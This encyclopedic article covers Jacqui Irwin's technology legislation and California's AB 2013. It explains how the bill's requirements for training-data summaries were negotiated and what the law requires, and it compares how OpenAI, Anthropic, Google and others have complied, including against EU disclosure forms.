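# Jacqui Irwin and AB 2013, California's AI training-data transparency law

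## Irwin's career, her technology and privacy bills, and her views on regulating AI

Jacqui Irwin is an American politician and former systems engineer. She is the author of Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a California law on generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces new text, images, video or sound. As the bill's author, she introduced it and carried it through the state Assembly and Senate. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required developers who offer generative AI systems to the public to publish a summary of the data used to train them. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court on constitutional grounds.

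Irwin, a Democrat, studied systems engineering at the University of California, San Diego. She then worked for three years at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and for five at Teledyne, an aerospace and technology company based in Thousand Oaks, north-west of Los Angeles. At the laboratory she troubleshot launches of the US Navy's Trident II nuclear missiles, according to KQED's *The Legislature’s Top Expert on Tech is Taking on the Industry*, a 2024 profile by reporters from the news organisation CalMatters. She joined the Thousand Oaks planning commission in 2003, later served three terms on the city council and two as mayor, and won her Assembly seat in 2014. In Sacramento she has co-chaired the Legislature's technology caucus, chaired a select committee on cybersecurity and sat on the Assembly's privacy committee, which hears many of the state's AI bills.

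In November 2026 Irwin won the US House seat for California's 26th district, as Orozco reported in *Salud Carbajal wins reelection in 24th Congressional District* (2026). She takes office on 3 January 2027. Deborah Klein Lopez, who won Irwin's Assembly seat, takes it over on 7 December 2026, because California's constitution starts new Assembly terms on the first Monday in December after an election.

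### Security of state agencies and connected devices

AB 2013 followed a decade of technology bills by Irwin. In 2024 her office gave CalMatters a "non-exhaustive" list of 13 others, most of which had passed. The early ones dealt with computer security, starting with the state's own systems.

Government Technology reported in 2015 that 73 of 77 state agencies that answered a survey by State Auditor Elaine Howle did not fully comply with information security standards, and that about a third did not expect to comply until 2018 or later. The Department of Technology was allowed to test agencies' security but was not required to. It did only a few assessments a year, which cost $10,000 to $40,000 each, according to the trade publication Techwire. Irwin pointed out that at this pace, assessing every agency would take about 20 years.

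Irwin responded with AB 670, which turned the power into a duty. According to the California State Assembly's (2015) floor analysis of May 2015, the bill at first required an assessment of every state agency at least once every two years. By September, according to the Assembly's later analysis, this had been reduced to a minimum of 35 independent assessments a year across the whole government, with each assessed agency paying for its own. At that rate, assessing the 77 agencies in the auditor's survey would take a little over two years, so even the weaker version was a large change from a few assessments a year. The Assembly approved the final text by 79 votes to none, and the governor signed it on 6 October 2015, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2015). Funding was still a difficulty in 2021, when Irwin wanted another oversight hearing on the state's information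 security and Techwire listed funding the AB 670 assessments in advance among her committee's interests.

Her next major security law, AB 1906 of 2018, applied to private companies. It required manufacturers to give any connected device sold in California "reasonable security features". These devices, known as the "Internet of Things", include cameras, thermostats and toys that connect to the internet, often with weak protection against intruders. In *Assemblymember Irwin Bill to prevent hacking of IoT devices signed into law* (2018), a release from her office, Irwin argued that as people relied more on such devices, insecure ones became a threat to individuals, businesses and the state, since attackers could turn a household's own equipment against it. Arnold & Porter's *California Governor Signs into Law Bill Requiring Internet-Connected Devices* (2018), a law firm's briefing, called AB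 1906 the first state law of its kind and noted that it also contained specific rules on default passwords. A nearly identical bill, SB 327 by Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, passed alongside it.

Industry groups objected mainly to the word "reasonable". The Security Industry Association, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association and the California Manufacturers and Technology Association complained that the bill left the required features undefined, Techwire reported. The Telecommunications Industry Association (2018) asked Governor Jerry Brown to veto both bills, arguing that they would not make devices more secure and would harm manufacturers, consumers and businesses. The bill passed 29 to 8 in the Senate and 60 to 17 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1906* (2018), and Brown signed it on 28 September 2018. Manufacturers had until 1 January 2020 to comply, and the Office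 of Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin (2018) announced that she would meet with them before then to help them.

The complaint about vagueness had some merit, and Irwin later proposed a way for manufacturers to avoid the problem. Under her AB 2392 of 2022, a device would count as reasonably secure if it met a labelling scheme based on criteria from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2392 (Irwin)* (2022) explains. A company could then check its product against a published list instead of guessing what a court would find reasonable. AB 2013 centres on another undefined phrase, the "high-level summary" of training data that a developer must publish, but has no such list.

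Irwin had less success with her later bills on the state's own systems. AB 581, introduced in 2021, would have made all state agencies review and implement NIST guidelines on receiving reports of security vulnerabilities, coordinating a response and publishing the fix. It covered the elected constitutional offices, which the governor does not control. The bill stalled in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee and was still there when Irwin discussed it with Techwire the following year. AB 749, on uniform security standards for state agencies, reached the Senate in the 2023–24 session but went no further. AB 869 concerned "Zero Trust", a design in which a network checks every user and device each time, even those already inside it. It had not moved past introduction by July 2026, according to the legislative record in the California Target Book's *Jacqui Irwin*.

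The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists six bills by Irwin. Three became law: AB 2013, AB 1637 on local governments' websites and email addresses, and AB 2426 on false advertising of digital goods. A bill on data breaches, a bill to set up a state council on cybersecurity education, and AB 749 failed.

### The privacy act and the Ring criticism

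The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) is the state's main privacy law for businesses. It gives Californians the right to learn what personal information a company has collected about them, to have it deleted, and to forbid its sale. In 2019, before the act took effect, Irwin introduced AB 874 to revise its definition of personal information. The Legislature passed the bill without a dissenting vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

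KQED describes a 2019 bill of Irwin's as her most controversial technology legislation, because critics said it would have weakened the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) for the benefit of the tech industry. At the time, her husband, Jon Irwin, was chief operating officer of Ring, an Amazon-owned maker of internet-connected doorbells and cameras. The CCPA regulated Ring, so narrowing the act could have lightened the company's obligations.

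Irwin denied having a conflict of interest. She told Politico it was offensive to assume she was working for her husband's company, given her own professional background. She also said she consults the Assembly's ethics officer on any potential conflict. The profile covered the subject again in 2024, after her husband had left Amazon. Her disclosures to state ethics officials showed that the family had sold between $300,000 and $3 million of Amazon stock in the previous year. She declined to give a more exact figure and said investments play no part in her decisions.

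The critics were right that Irwin appeared to have a conflict of interest, because she was rewriting a law that governed her husband's employer and the household had a large stake in the parent company. That does not establish that the connection influenced the bills, and KQED reported no evidence that Ring had asked for them. The unanimous vote for AB 874 shows that her colleagues did not regard that bill as a favour to one company, but not why she introduced the bill that critics attacked. Her device law from the year before had also put new duties on companies that make connected cameras and doorbells, as Ring does.

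TechNet, a lobbying group for large technology companies, named Irwin its Legislator of the Year in 2017, and the industry has given at least $288,000 to her campaigns. Yet from 2015 to 2024 her votes matched TechNet's positions only 28% of the time, by CalMatters' count. That figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for other Democrats, since TechNet may take positions mostly on bills it wants to stop. By 2024 TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and nearly every other lobby for the major technology companies opposed AB 2013. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has opposed some of Irwin's bills, told CalMatters that their disagreements rarely arose because Irwin misunderstood the technology.

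Irwin's privacy bills have also sought to limit data collection by government. Cities that license electric scooters and bicycles had begun to collect data on where people ride them. AB 859, which Irwin carried with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have let public agencies collect such data only after operators had removed identifying details and combined the records of many riders. It would also have limited how agencies shared the data, but it stalled in the Appropriations Committee. In her interview with Techwire, Irwin said local governments were violating Californians' privacy by collecting the data. She objected to a precedent in which the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on government searches, could be "circumvented using transportation planners instead of police officers".

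### AB 979 and the security of AI systems

After AB 2013 became law, Irwin introduced her next AI bill as a placeholder on 20 February 2025. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025) then consisted of one sentence declaring the Legislature's intent to pass legislation relating to artificial intelligence. California legislators often file such placeholders to meet the deadline for new bills and add the substance later, as Irwin did in April.

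The new text dealt with attacks on AI systems themselves. In one such attack, model poisoning, an intruder tampers with a model's training data or feeds it crafted inputs so that it gives the answers the intruder wants. A poisoned model might fail to recognise certain kinds of malicious software. California was then running five generative AI pilot projects in state government, but its reporting system for cyber threats had no explicit focus on AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 979 (Irwin)* (2025). In January 2025 a federal partnership of agencies and companies had published a "playbook" for sharing information about threats to AI, but participation was voluntary.

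AB 979 requires the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the hub for the state's cyber defence, to write a Californian version of the federal playbook. The main difference is that companies selling AI services to the state must report the threats and vulnerabilities they know of in those services. Other companies may take part. Information shared under the Californian playbook is confidential, and only state employees and contractors with approval may see it.

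The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, supported the bill, and the committee recorded no opposition. The Assembly gave final approval by 79 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB979* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 3 October 2025. During the bill's passage, legislators moved the playbook's deadline from 1 July 2026 to 1 January 2027, the date in the California Legislature's final *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025).

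Like AB 2013, AB 979 requires AI companies to disclose information they might prefer to keep private, but only AB 2013 met organised resistance. This is probably because AB 2013 makes developers disclose information publicly, where competitors can see it, while a supplier reporting a flaw under AB 979 does so in confidence to a customer who has bought the product.

### Views on AI regulation

Irwin's public statements on AI favour disclosure and tend to present regulation as a help to the industry. In her written case for AB 979, she told the committee that the Legislature's role in AI policy must continue to focus on "transparency between developers and users" to build trust in the technology and acceptance of it. In the same passage, she wrote that the state has a "compelling interest" in supporting the development and use of AI. A year earlier, at a hearing on AB 2013, she had said that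 consumers' confidence in AI was growing more slowly than industry's use of it. On this view, a lack of trust holds the technology back, and information about how companies build their systems would remedy that. The argument assumes that people who learn more about an AI system will trust it more, but what they learn may instead put them off.

She also urged legislators to take their time. On 27 February 2024, the Assembly's privacy committee held its first informational hearing on AI since 2018. Members had introduced more than 30 AI bills in the Assembly alone that year. Irwin spoke as co-chair of an AI task force at the National Conference of State Legislatures. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she says that she had spent two years asking about the risks and benefits of AI. She wanted California to remain "a responsible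 leader in the industry" and warned that legislating on such a complex technology required a great deal of forethought.

Irwin's work with other states is relevant to whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In her Techwire interview, she predicted that without more consistency between state privacy laws, there would be "a bigger and bigger push" for a national one. For AI, a US House budget bill in May 2025 instead included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation. The bill came seven months before developers had to comply with AB 2013, and the moratorium would probably have stopped California from enforcing that law.

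Irwin was one of more than 30 Californian legislators, from both parties, who signed a letter against the moratorium. *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets out their case. They called the moratorium "reckless, unnecessary, and likely unconstitutional" and listed harms that states would be unable to address, including AI-generated sexual images of children and chatbots that form inappropriate relationships with minors. They argued that states had to keep their power to act because Congress had passed no AI law, and that state laws could serve as models for a federal one.

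The letter's constitutional argument rests on *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress may not order states not to legislate, but Congress can displace state laws when it regulates private companies itself or grants them a right to be free of state rules. The signatories' argument was therefore plausible but open to dispute, since a defender of the moratorium could have described it as granting companies such a right. No court had to decide, because the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

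The letter's signatories supported targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI systems and conceded that a "patchwork" of differing state rules was undesirable. This fits with what Irwin had said about privacy: she wanted consistent rules across the country, but opposed a plan that would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones.

AI was not prominent in Irwin's run for Congress. She entered the race in January 2026, after the Democratic incumbent, Julia Brownley, announced she would retire. *Two candidates seek an open congressional seat* (Orozco, 2026) describes the district as running from Oxnard and the Santa Clara River Valley to Calabasas. Irwin took 41.3% of the vote in the June primary and then defeated Sam Gallucci, a Republican pastor. On her campaign's home page, she promised to fight President Trump's "assault on our democracy" and to prioritize public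 safety, affordability and the needs of Ventura County. The page introduced her as an engineer but did not mention AI. Political committees funded by the cryptocurrency industry spent $366,028 to support her in the primary, according to *CA H 26*, Citation Needed's tracker of such spending. The tracker recorded no primary spending by committees focused on AI.

### Training data and generative AI

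Understanding AB 2013 requires a few technical terms. Most current AI systems learn patterns from examples, called training data, instead of being programmed rule by rule. At the 2024 hearing, Brandie Nonnecke, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated how much these examples matter. A system that has learned to call anything round and red with a stem an apple will reject a green apple and accept a red tomato. Developers try to catch such mistakes by holding back some examples from training and testing the system on them. Predictive AI, such as the software that suggests films to Netflix users, typically learns from a small, specific dataset. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, learns from enormous collections, including much of the text on the internet, and uses the patterns to produce new material. Developers often then fine-tune the model, training it further on a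 smaller, selected set of examples to suit it to a task or a style of answer. Some of the examples may be synthetic data, which a computer has generated to resemble real data. A developer might use synthetic data where real examples are scarce or contain private information.

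## How AB 2013 was written and what it requires

When Irwin introduced AB 2013 on 31 January 2024, AI developers could decide how much to reveal about their training data. Irwin sponsored the bill herself, although outside groups often draft and promote California bills. The Transparency Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for AI disclosure rules, sent witnesses to the hearings. It also suggested changes to the text, according to its *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*.

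### The case for the bill

*AB 2013* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes Irwin's written argument. Besides the lag in consumer confidence, she pointed to people's valid questions about how companies build these systems and whether the systems are better than what they replace. She argued that building confidence had to start with "the foundations", meaning the choice of training data. In her view, information about the data would let people decide whether to trust a system, compare it with its competitors, and compensate for its weaknesses. For example, a business that learned that a chatbot's data ended in 2023 could check the chatbot's answers about later events.

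The committee's staff added their own reasons, citing the saying "garbage in, garbage out" and pointing out that buyers had no information about what data went into the models. Stanford researchers had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a commonly used collection of training images gathered automatically from the internet. Such mistakes are expensive to correct because, according to the staff, a developer can remove data from a finished model only by retraining it from scratch. The staff also warned about synthetic data, because a model that learns from its own output can amplify its errors until its answers become useless, which researchers call model collapse.

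The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) put more weight on bias, privacy and copyright. It cited a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI and Google had transcribed YouTube videos for text, possibly infringing the creators' copyright. It also noted that OpenAI had refused, citing competition and safety, to explain how it built the dataset for GPT-4, then its leading model.

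These aims call for different kinds of disclosure. A consumer may need only a short, readable summary, while a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books needs a list of works. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, wrote to the Assembly committee that technical documents would suit engineers and scientists, but that without rules on format the disclosures would be "virtually useless" to anyone without training. The Legislature never added such rules, which makes it harder for consumers to compare systems as Irwin intended.

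### How the text changed

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) was short and applied to AI of all kinds. For each dataset, a developer would have had to give the source or owner, the categories of data, the period of collection, the dates of first and last use, and whether the data was bought, licensed or in the public domain. It would also have had to disclose any use of synthetic data. The bill had a single deadline, 1 January 2026, and no exemptions.

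Irwin's amendments of 22 April made the bill more demanding. They expanded the list of required information about each dataset from five items to eleven, according to the successive versions on CalMatters' *AB 2013* page. The additions included the number of data points, sample values, whether the dataset contained copyrighted material or personal information, and a description of any data cleaning. Developers would also have to post documentation before each later release, and "training" now included testing, validation and fine-tuning. These changes favoured consumers and copyright owners, while developers gained only an exemption for systems whose sole purpose is security.

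An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless Irwin limited it to "high-risk" AI, narrowed the definitions of "training" and "developer", exempted systems already in use, and ruled out lawsuits by private individuals. It argued that skill in selecting data helps distinguish developers from one another, so disclosure could expose trade secrets. It also doubted that the disclosures would be useful, since knowing a model's training data does not show how well the model will do a particular job. That objection is fair about performance, which buyers can test directly, but they cannot easily test whether a model learned from personal information or copyrighted work.

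The committee's staff rejected most of the coalition's requests. They called the definition of "developer" "broad, but not vague" and saw no reason why consumers should know less about existing products than about new ones. But they accepted that developers might have no record of when they first and last used an old dataset. They also took seriously the concern that trade secrets could be exposed, because competitors might combine descriptions that were harmless on their own to work out exactly what data a company had used.

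The amendments of 2 May required a "high-level summary of the datasets" instead of a description of each one. This probably helped developers more than any other change to the disclosures, since a company with hundreds of datasets could describe them together. The amendments did not define "high-level", which created the law's main uncertainty.

The Senate version of 17 June made further concessions:

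- Developers could give the number of data points in general ranges.
- When they merged datasets, they no longer had to make separate disclosures for the originals.
- Systems for flying aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to federal bodies, became exempt.
- Systems that a company builds only for its affiliates or for a hospital's medical staff fell outside the bill.
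- For systems available before 2025, developers could rely on information "reasonably available" to them. If they found none, they could explain how they had searched.

Opponents still wanted further changes. TechNet and its allies told the Senate committee that the definition of AI would cover even simple statistical models. They asked for a reference to "varying levels of autonomy", although the May amendments had already added very similar words. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that disclosure would reveal business strategies and that the phrase "but not be limited to", which introduced the list of disclosures, left companies unsure what else they had to publish.

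Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, answered the trade-secret argument at the Senate hearing in June. He said that developers largely use the same data and that their models differ because of their training methods, which the bill left private. In the Transparency Coalition's *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, he also asks why companies announce their data licensing deals if the data is secret. However, those announcements cover only data that companies pay for, not what they collect from the web without asking. And if developers mostly use the same data, a summary of it will not help consumers much in choosing between models.

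The final amendments, on 19 August, limited the bill to generative AI, so it no longer covered predictive systems such as those an insurer might use to estimate risk. On 28 June, the Senate's analysts had listed 11 opponents, including three insurance associations and groups for bankers and land title companies. By 20 August, they listed only Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association. The financial groups probably dropped their opposition because of the narrower scope.

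The California Labor Federation lost the most from this change. It had supported the bill partly because employers use AI to hire and evaluate workers, and many of those systems are predictive. The federation was still listed as a supporter afterward.

The August amendments also reduced the detail that developers had to publish. Before then, the bill would have required them to define each category of data and give its format and sample values, which would have made pieces of the training data public. The amended bill required only a description of the "types of data points". Similarly, developers had to disclose whether and why they had cleaned the data, but not how.

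The August text replaced the June concession for older systems with a cut-off date. It exempted systems released before 2022 unless their developers substantially modified them later. The law therefore covers the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A company that had released a model in 2023 and kept poor records could no longer comply by explaining that it had searched and found nothing.

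The amendments met the industry's objections only in part:

| Objection | Result in the final law |
|---|---|
| Cover only high-risk AI | Partly met: covers only generative AI, but at any level of risk |
| Narrow "training" | Mostly unmet: testing, validation and fine-tuning by the developer still count |
| Narrow "developer" | Partly met: excludes systems only for affiliates or hospital medical staff, and defines substantial modification |
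| Leave out existing systems | Partly met: leaves out systems from before 2022 |
| Rule out private lawsuits | Unmet |
| Protect business secrets | Partly met: requires less detail, but has no trade-secret exemption |
| Remove "but not be limited to" | Unmet |

Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that the act does not override California's existing trade secret protections. In 2025 legislators corrected the grammar of the phrase that Chamber of Progress disliked. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows that it now reads "but not limited to", so the list is still open-ended.

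### The votes

| Date in 2024 | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 1 |
| 20 May | Full Assembly | 56 | 8 |
| 25 June | Senate Judiciary Committee | 10 | 1 |
| 26 August | Full Senate | 38 | 0 |
| 27 August | Full Assembly, on the Senate's amendments | 75 | 0 |

Sources disagree about two of these votes. Tech Policy Press' online tracker entry *California Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024) gives the May vote as 52 to 8. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), names 56 members in favour, and the tracker's later entry, *California Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also gives 56. For the Senate vote, one Assembly analysis gives 39 to 0, but the bill's official history, which Plural Policy's *AB 2013* reproduces, gives 38 to 0.

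Eight members, all Republicans, voted against the bill in May, but nobody in either house voted against the narrower August text. In late September the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined the Transparency Coalition (2024) and other groups in urging Governor Newsom to sign the bill, which he did on 28 September.

### What the final law requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to developers of generative AI, which it defines as AI that can produce synthetic content, such as text, images, video or audio, that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data. A developer is any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system or service for members of the public to use. The law sets no minimum size for developers, so it applies to one-person businesses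 as well as to Google.

A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" how a system functions or performs. The definition expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning.

The law covers systems and substantial modifications released on or after 1 January 2022 if the public in California can use them, whether free or paid. Developers had until 1 January 2026 to post the documentation on their websites. Since then, they have had to post it before each release of a new system or substantial modification.

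The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets, covering at least these twelve items:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, for which general ranges are enough; for datasets that keep changing, the developer may estimate.
4. The types of data points, meaning the kinds of label if the data has labels and its general characteristics if not.
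5. Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or whether all of it is in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they contain personal information, as the CCPA defines it.
8. Whether they contain aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise changed the data, and for what purpose.
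10. The period in which the data was collected, with a notice if collection continues.
11. The dates when the developer first used the datasets in building the system.
12. Whether the developer used, or continues to use, synthetic data. Explaining why is optional.

"Data" seems to have a wide meaning here. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads it as any item used in training, including creative works, because the fifth required disclosure mentions copyright, and US copyright law does not protect bare data points.

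Developers can answer several of the items with just a yes or no. For example, they can answer "yes" to the copyright question without naming a book, a song or an author. The first item could reveal more, but developers can list either "sources or owners", and a source might be as general as "public websites". The final law is therefore more useful to a consumer who wants a rough idea of the data than to an artist looking for a particular work.

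The law exempts three kinds of system:

- Systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, for example by detecting intrusions, resisting fraud or protecting people's physical safety.
- Systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace.
- Systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal body.

The exemptions are narrow. They do not cover a general chatbot that can also detect fraud, or a military system that the developer also sells to a state police force.

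### An example

A hypothetical three-person firm makes a gardening chatbot by fine-tuning an open model, which anyone may download and adapt, on 30,000 pairs of questions and answers. The firm licensed 20,000 of the pairs from a gardening magazine that published them between 2015 and 2024. Another AI model produced the other 10,000 by imitating the magazine's pairs. The firm tests the chatbot on 500 more pairs from the magazine and releases it to the public on 1 March 2026.

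If the fine-tuning makes the chatbot materially better at gardening questions, the firm has substantially modified a generative AI system and counts as a developer. It must post a page about the data on its website before the launch. The firm could state there that the data came from a gardening magazine under licence and from an AI model, that it used the data to teach the chatbot to give planting advice, and that the data consists of 10,000 to 50,000 unlabelled questions and answers. It would add that the magazine's text is under copyright and includes readers' names, which are personal information, but no aggregate consumer information. It would also state that it removed duplicates to improve the answers, when it and the magazine collected the material, and that it first used the material in January 2026. The 500 test questions also count as training data, because the law treats testing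 as training.

Even in this simple case, some of the firm's duties are unclear. According to an Assembly analysis of 27 August 2024, reproduced by CalMatters, the Senate limited disclosure to a system's original developers, even if a third party later fine-tunes it. On that reading, the firm would not have to disclose anything. But under the statute, anyone who substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it, is also a developer. The analyst may have meant only that original developers need not report data that others add later. California courts begin with a statute's wording and usually consult legislative documents only if the wording is ambiguous, so relying on the analysis would be risky for the firm.

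It is also unclear whether the firm must describe the data used to train the open model. The main duty covers data "used by the developer", which here means the gardening questions. But the summary must cover datasets used in "the development" of the system, and the chatbot also depends on the open model's training data. The narrower reading, which covers only the gardening questions, seems better because the summary is part of the documentation of the developer's own data. It is also more practical, since the firm may be unable to find out what the original developer used. But if the original developer has published nothing, users will learn about the 30,500 gardening questions but not the far larger collection of data behind most of the chatbot's abilities.

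The firm must also decide what counts as a "data point", which the law does not define. It could be a question with its answer, a sentence or a single word, so the same material could amount to about 30,000 data points or several million. It is also unclear whether the high-level summary must name the magazine or can just call it "a gardening magazine".

If the firm later adds 300 new questions every month, it must post new documentation only when an update materially changes the chatbot's functions or performance. The law sets no threshold for a material change, so the firm has to judge each update itself.

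## What developers have published and how the law is enforced

The large developers that have published summaries have mostly taken "high-level" to mean very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. Shen, Liu and colleagues found in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that Google also wrote one brief statement for its whole range, from advertising tools and Pixel phones to YouTube and the Gemini models. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the law's items in order, but it also treats the Claude models as a group. xAI posted a disclosure even though it was suing to overturn the law. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the disclosure names only broad groups of data, such as public internet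 data and third-party material.

Smaller developers have chosen their own formats, since the law sets none. QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data* consists of questions and answers, while Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings. Inflection AI explains how its data serves the system's purpose by citing its mission to create models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)", without describing any dataset.

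### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and Johnston's critical essay *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* quote enough of Anthropic's document to compare it with OpenAI's. Both companies measure their data in tokens, which for text are words or parts of words.

| Item in the law | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | General: public data, partners, users and human trainers | General: public web pages, third-party providers, users and human evaluators |
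| Number of data points | General: "trillions of tokens" | General: "billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | General: text, images, audio and audiovisual content | More specific: text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data |
| Copyright | General: some data "may be protected" | General: some data "may" belong to others |
| Purchase or licence | General: access through partners | General: "commercial arrangements" |
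| Personal information | General: "may include" it | General: may include it "incidentally" |
| Aggregate consumer information | General: "may include" it | General: may include it if the sources do |
| Cleaning and its purpose | General: unnamed techniques, to improve performance and accuracy | General: tools that obscure sensitive data |
| Collection period | Specific: since about 2018, continuing | None for public web data: refers readers to each model's own documents |
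| First use | Specific: 2021 | None |
| Synthetic data | Specific: yes | Specific: yes |

Neither company names any dataset. Both also say that their data "may" include copyrighted work, although the law requires them to state whether it does, and a developer should be able to find out. Google is a little more direct in stating that some of its datasets do include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both.

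Anthropic's figure of "billions" may be true, since a trillion is a thousand billions, but it suggests a far smaller collection than a modern model needs. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. Johnston estimates that Anthropic's wording understates the true number by a factor of 10,000 to a million. The comparison with Llama 3 supports only the lower end of that range, because the upper end would mean about a quadrillion tokens.

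The missing dates are a more serious problem. Anthropic refers readers to the system card, a technical report that accompanies each model, for the collection period of its public web data. Johnston looked in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the company's newest public model, and found neither a collection period nor a date of first use. The law requires both. A high-level summary can still include a year, as OpenAI's does.

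Johnston also criticises Anthropic for leaving books out of its disclosure. In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, and it later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data after litigation exposed its downloads of pirated books. The law covers only data used for a released system, so the omission is a violation only if Anthropic trained a released model on those books, as Johnston assumes it did.

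The essay's title refers to a weaker complaint, that AI wrote Anthropic's document. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed the whole document as AI-generated. Because Pangram's makers report that it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, Johnston puts the chance that AI wrote the document at about 99.99%. That does not follow, because the chance also depends on how common AI writing is among such documents. The law does not forbid a company to write its summary with AI, as long as the summary contains the required information.

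In the main academic study of these disclosures, Shen and colleagues at Stanford University compared those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the aims behind the law. They found Anthropic's the most detailed, but concluded that none was specific enough to guarantee the protection of personal data or copyright, or to change how companies train their models. The study covered only three companies and did not score their disclosures, so it cannot show how many developers have complied, especially among the small firms that fine-tune other companies' models.

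Company-wide summaries also defeat Irwin's aim of helping people choose between systems and account for their weaknesses. OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018 and still does, which applies equally to its oldest and newest models. Users cannot compare two models from such a summary, or learn what changed when one replaced the other.

### The European Union's form

The European Union requires a summary for each general-purpose model, on a standard form that requires much more detail than California's law. Developers must place the amount of text, images, audio and video in one of three size bands, name large public datasets and web crawlers, and identify the models that generated synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) therefore includes facts missing from its California page: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion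 images, the use of Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), and the use of three earlier GPT models to generate synthetic data. Developers also report on later versions, as in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 (update for Grok 4.6)* (2026). Answers can still be vague. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band for text, which has no upper limit and groups OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an open model of three billion parameters. Google had answered three of the six questions about types of source. Where the form requires the most relevant domain names, OpenAI and xAI list only kinds of website, such as patent databases and "region-specific portals", in nearly the same words.

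The European summary also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's few specific answers in California. OpenAI gave 2018, the year the company itself began collecting data, but AB 2013 requires developers to state when "the data in the datasets were collected", regardless of who collected it. The summary dates the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so the oldest material probably came from archives that others had built.

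### What an illustrator can find out

Suppose an illustrator posted a drawing on her website in 2019 and wants to know whether an AI company trained on it. She can learn from OpenAI's California page that the company uses publicly available data, including images, that some of this data may be under copyright, and that collection has continued since about 2018. Her drawing could therefore be in the data, but so could almost any other picture on the public internet.

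She can learn more from the European summaries. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists "visual art works" among the training images and states that the company's crawler gathered material from January 2024 to June 2026. If she took her website down in 2022, that crawler cannot have found the drawing there. For GPT-6 Astra, she can check whether her site's robots.txt file, which contains instructions for crawlers, disallowed OpenAI's. Neither check settles whether the drawing was used, because someone may have copied it to social media or included it in a dataset that either company obtained elsewhere.

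AB 2013 does not require a searchable list of works. Shen and colleagues argue that a creator needs at least "membership access", which would let her submit a drawing, for example, and require the developer to say whether its training data contains it. This would be costly to provide, and someone would have to decide whether a cropped or recoloured copy counts as the same work. She cannot get a reliable answer by testing the model, because a model can learn from a picture without reproducing it. Even a clear "yes" might not help her, because she would have no copyright claim if the courts decide that training on her work is fair use, which needs no permission.

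### How the Unfair Competition Law would apply

AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no regulator to enforce it. In April 2024, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said enforcement would probably rely on the Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, so a breach of another statute can support a claim even if that statute has no penalty of its own.

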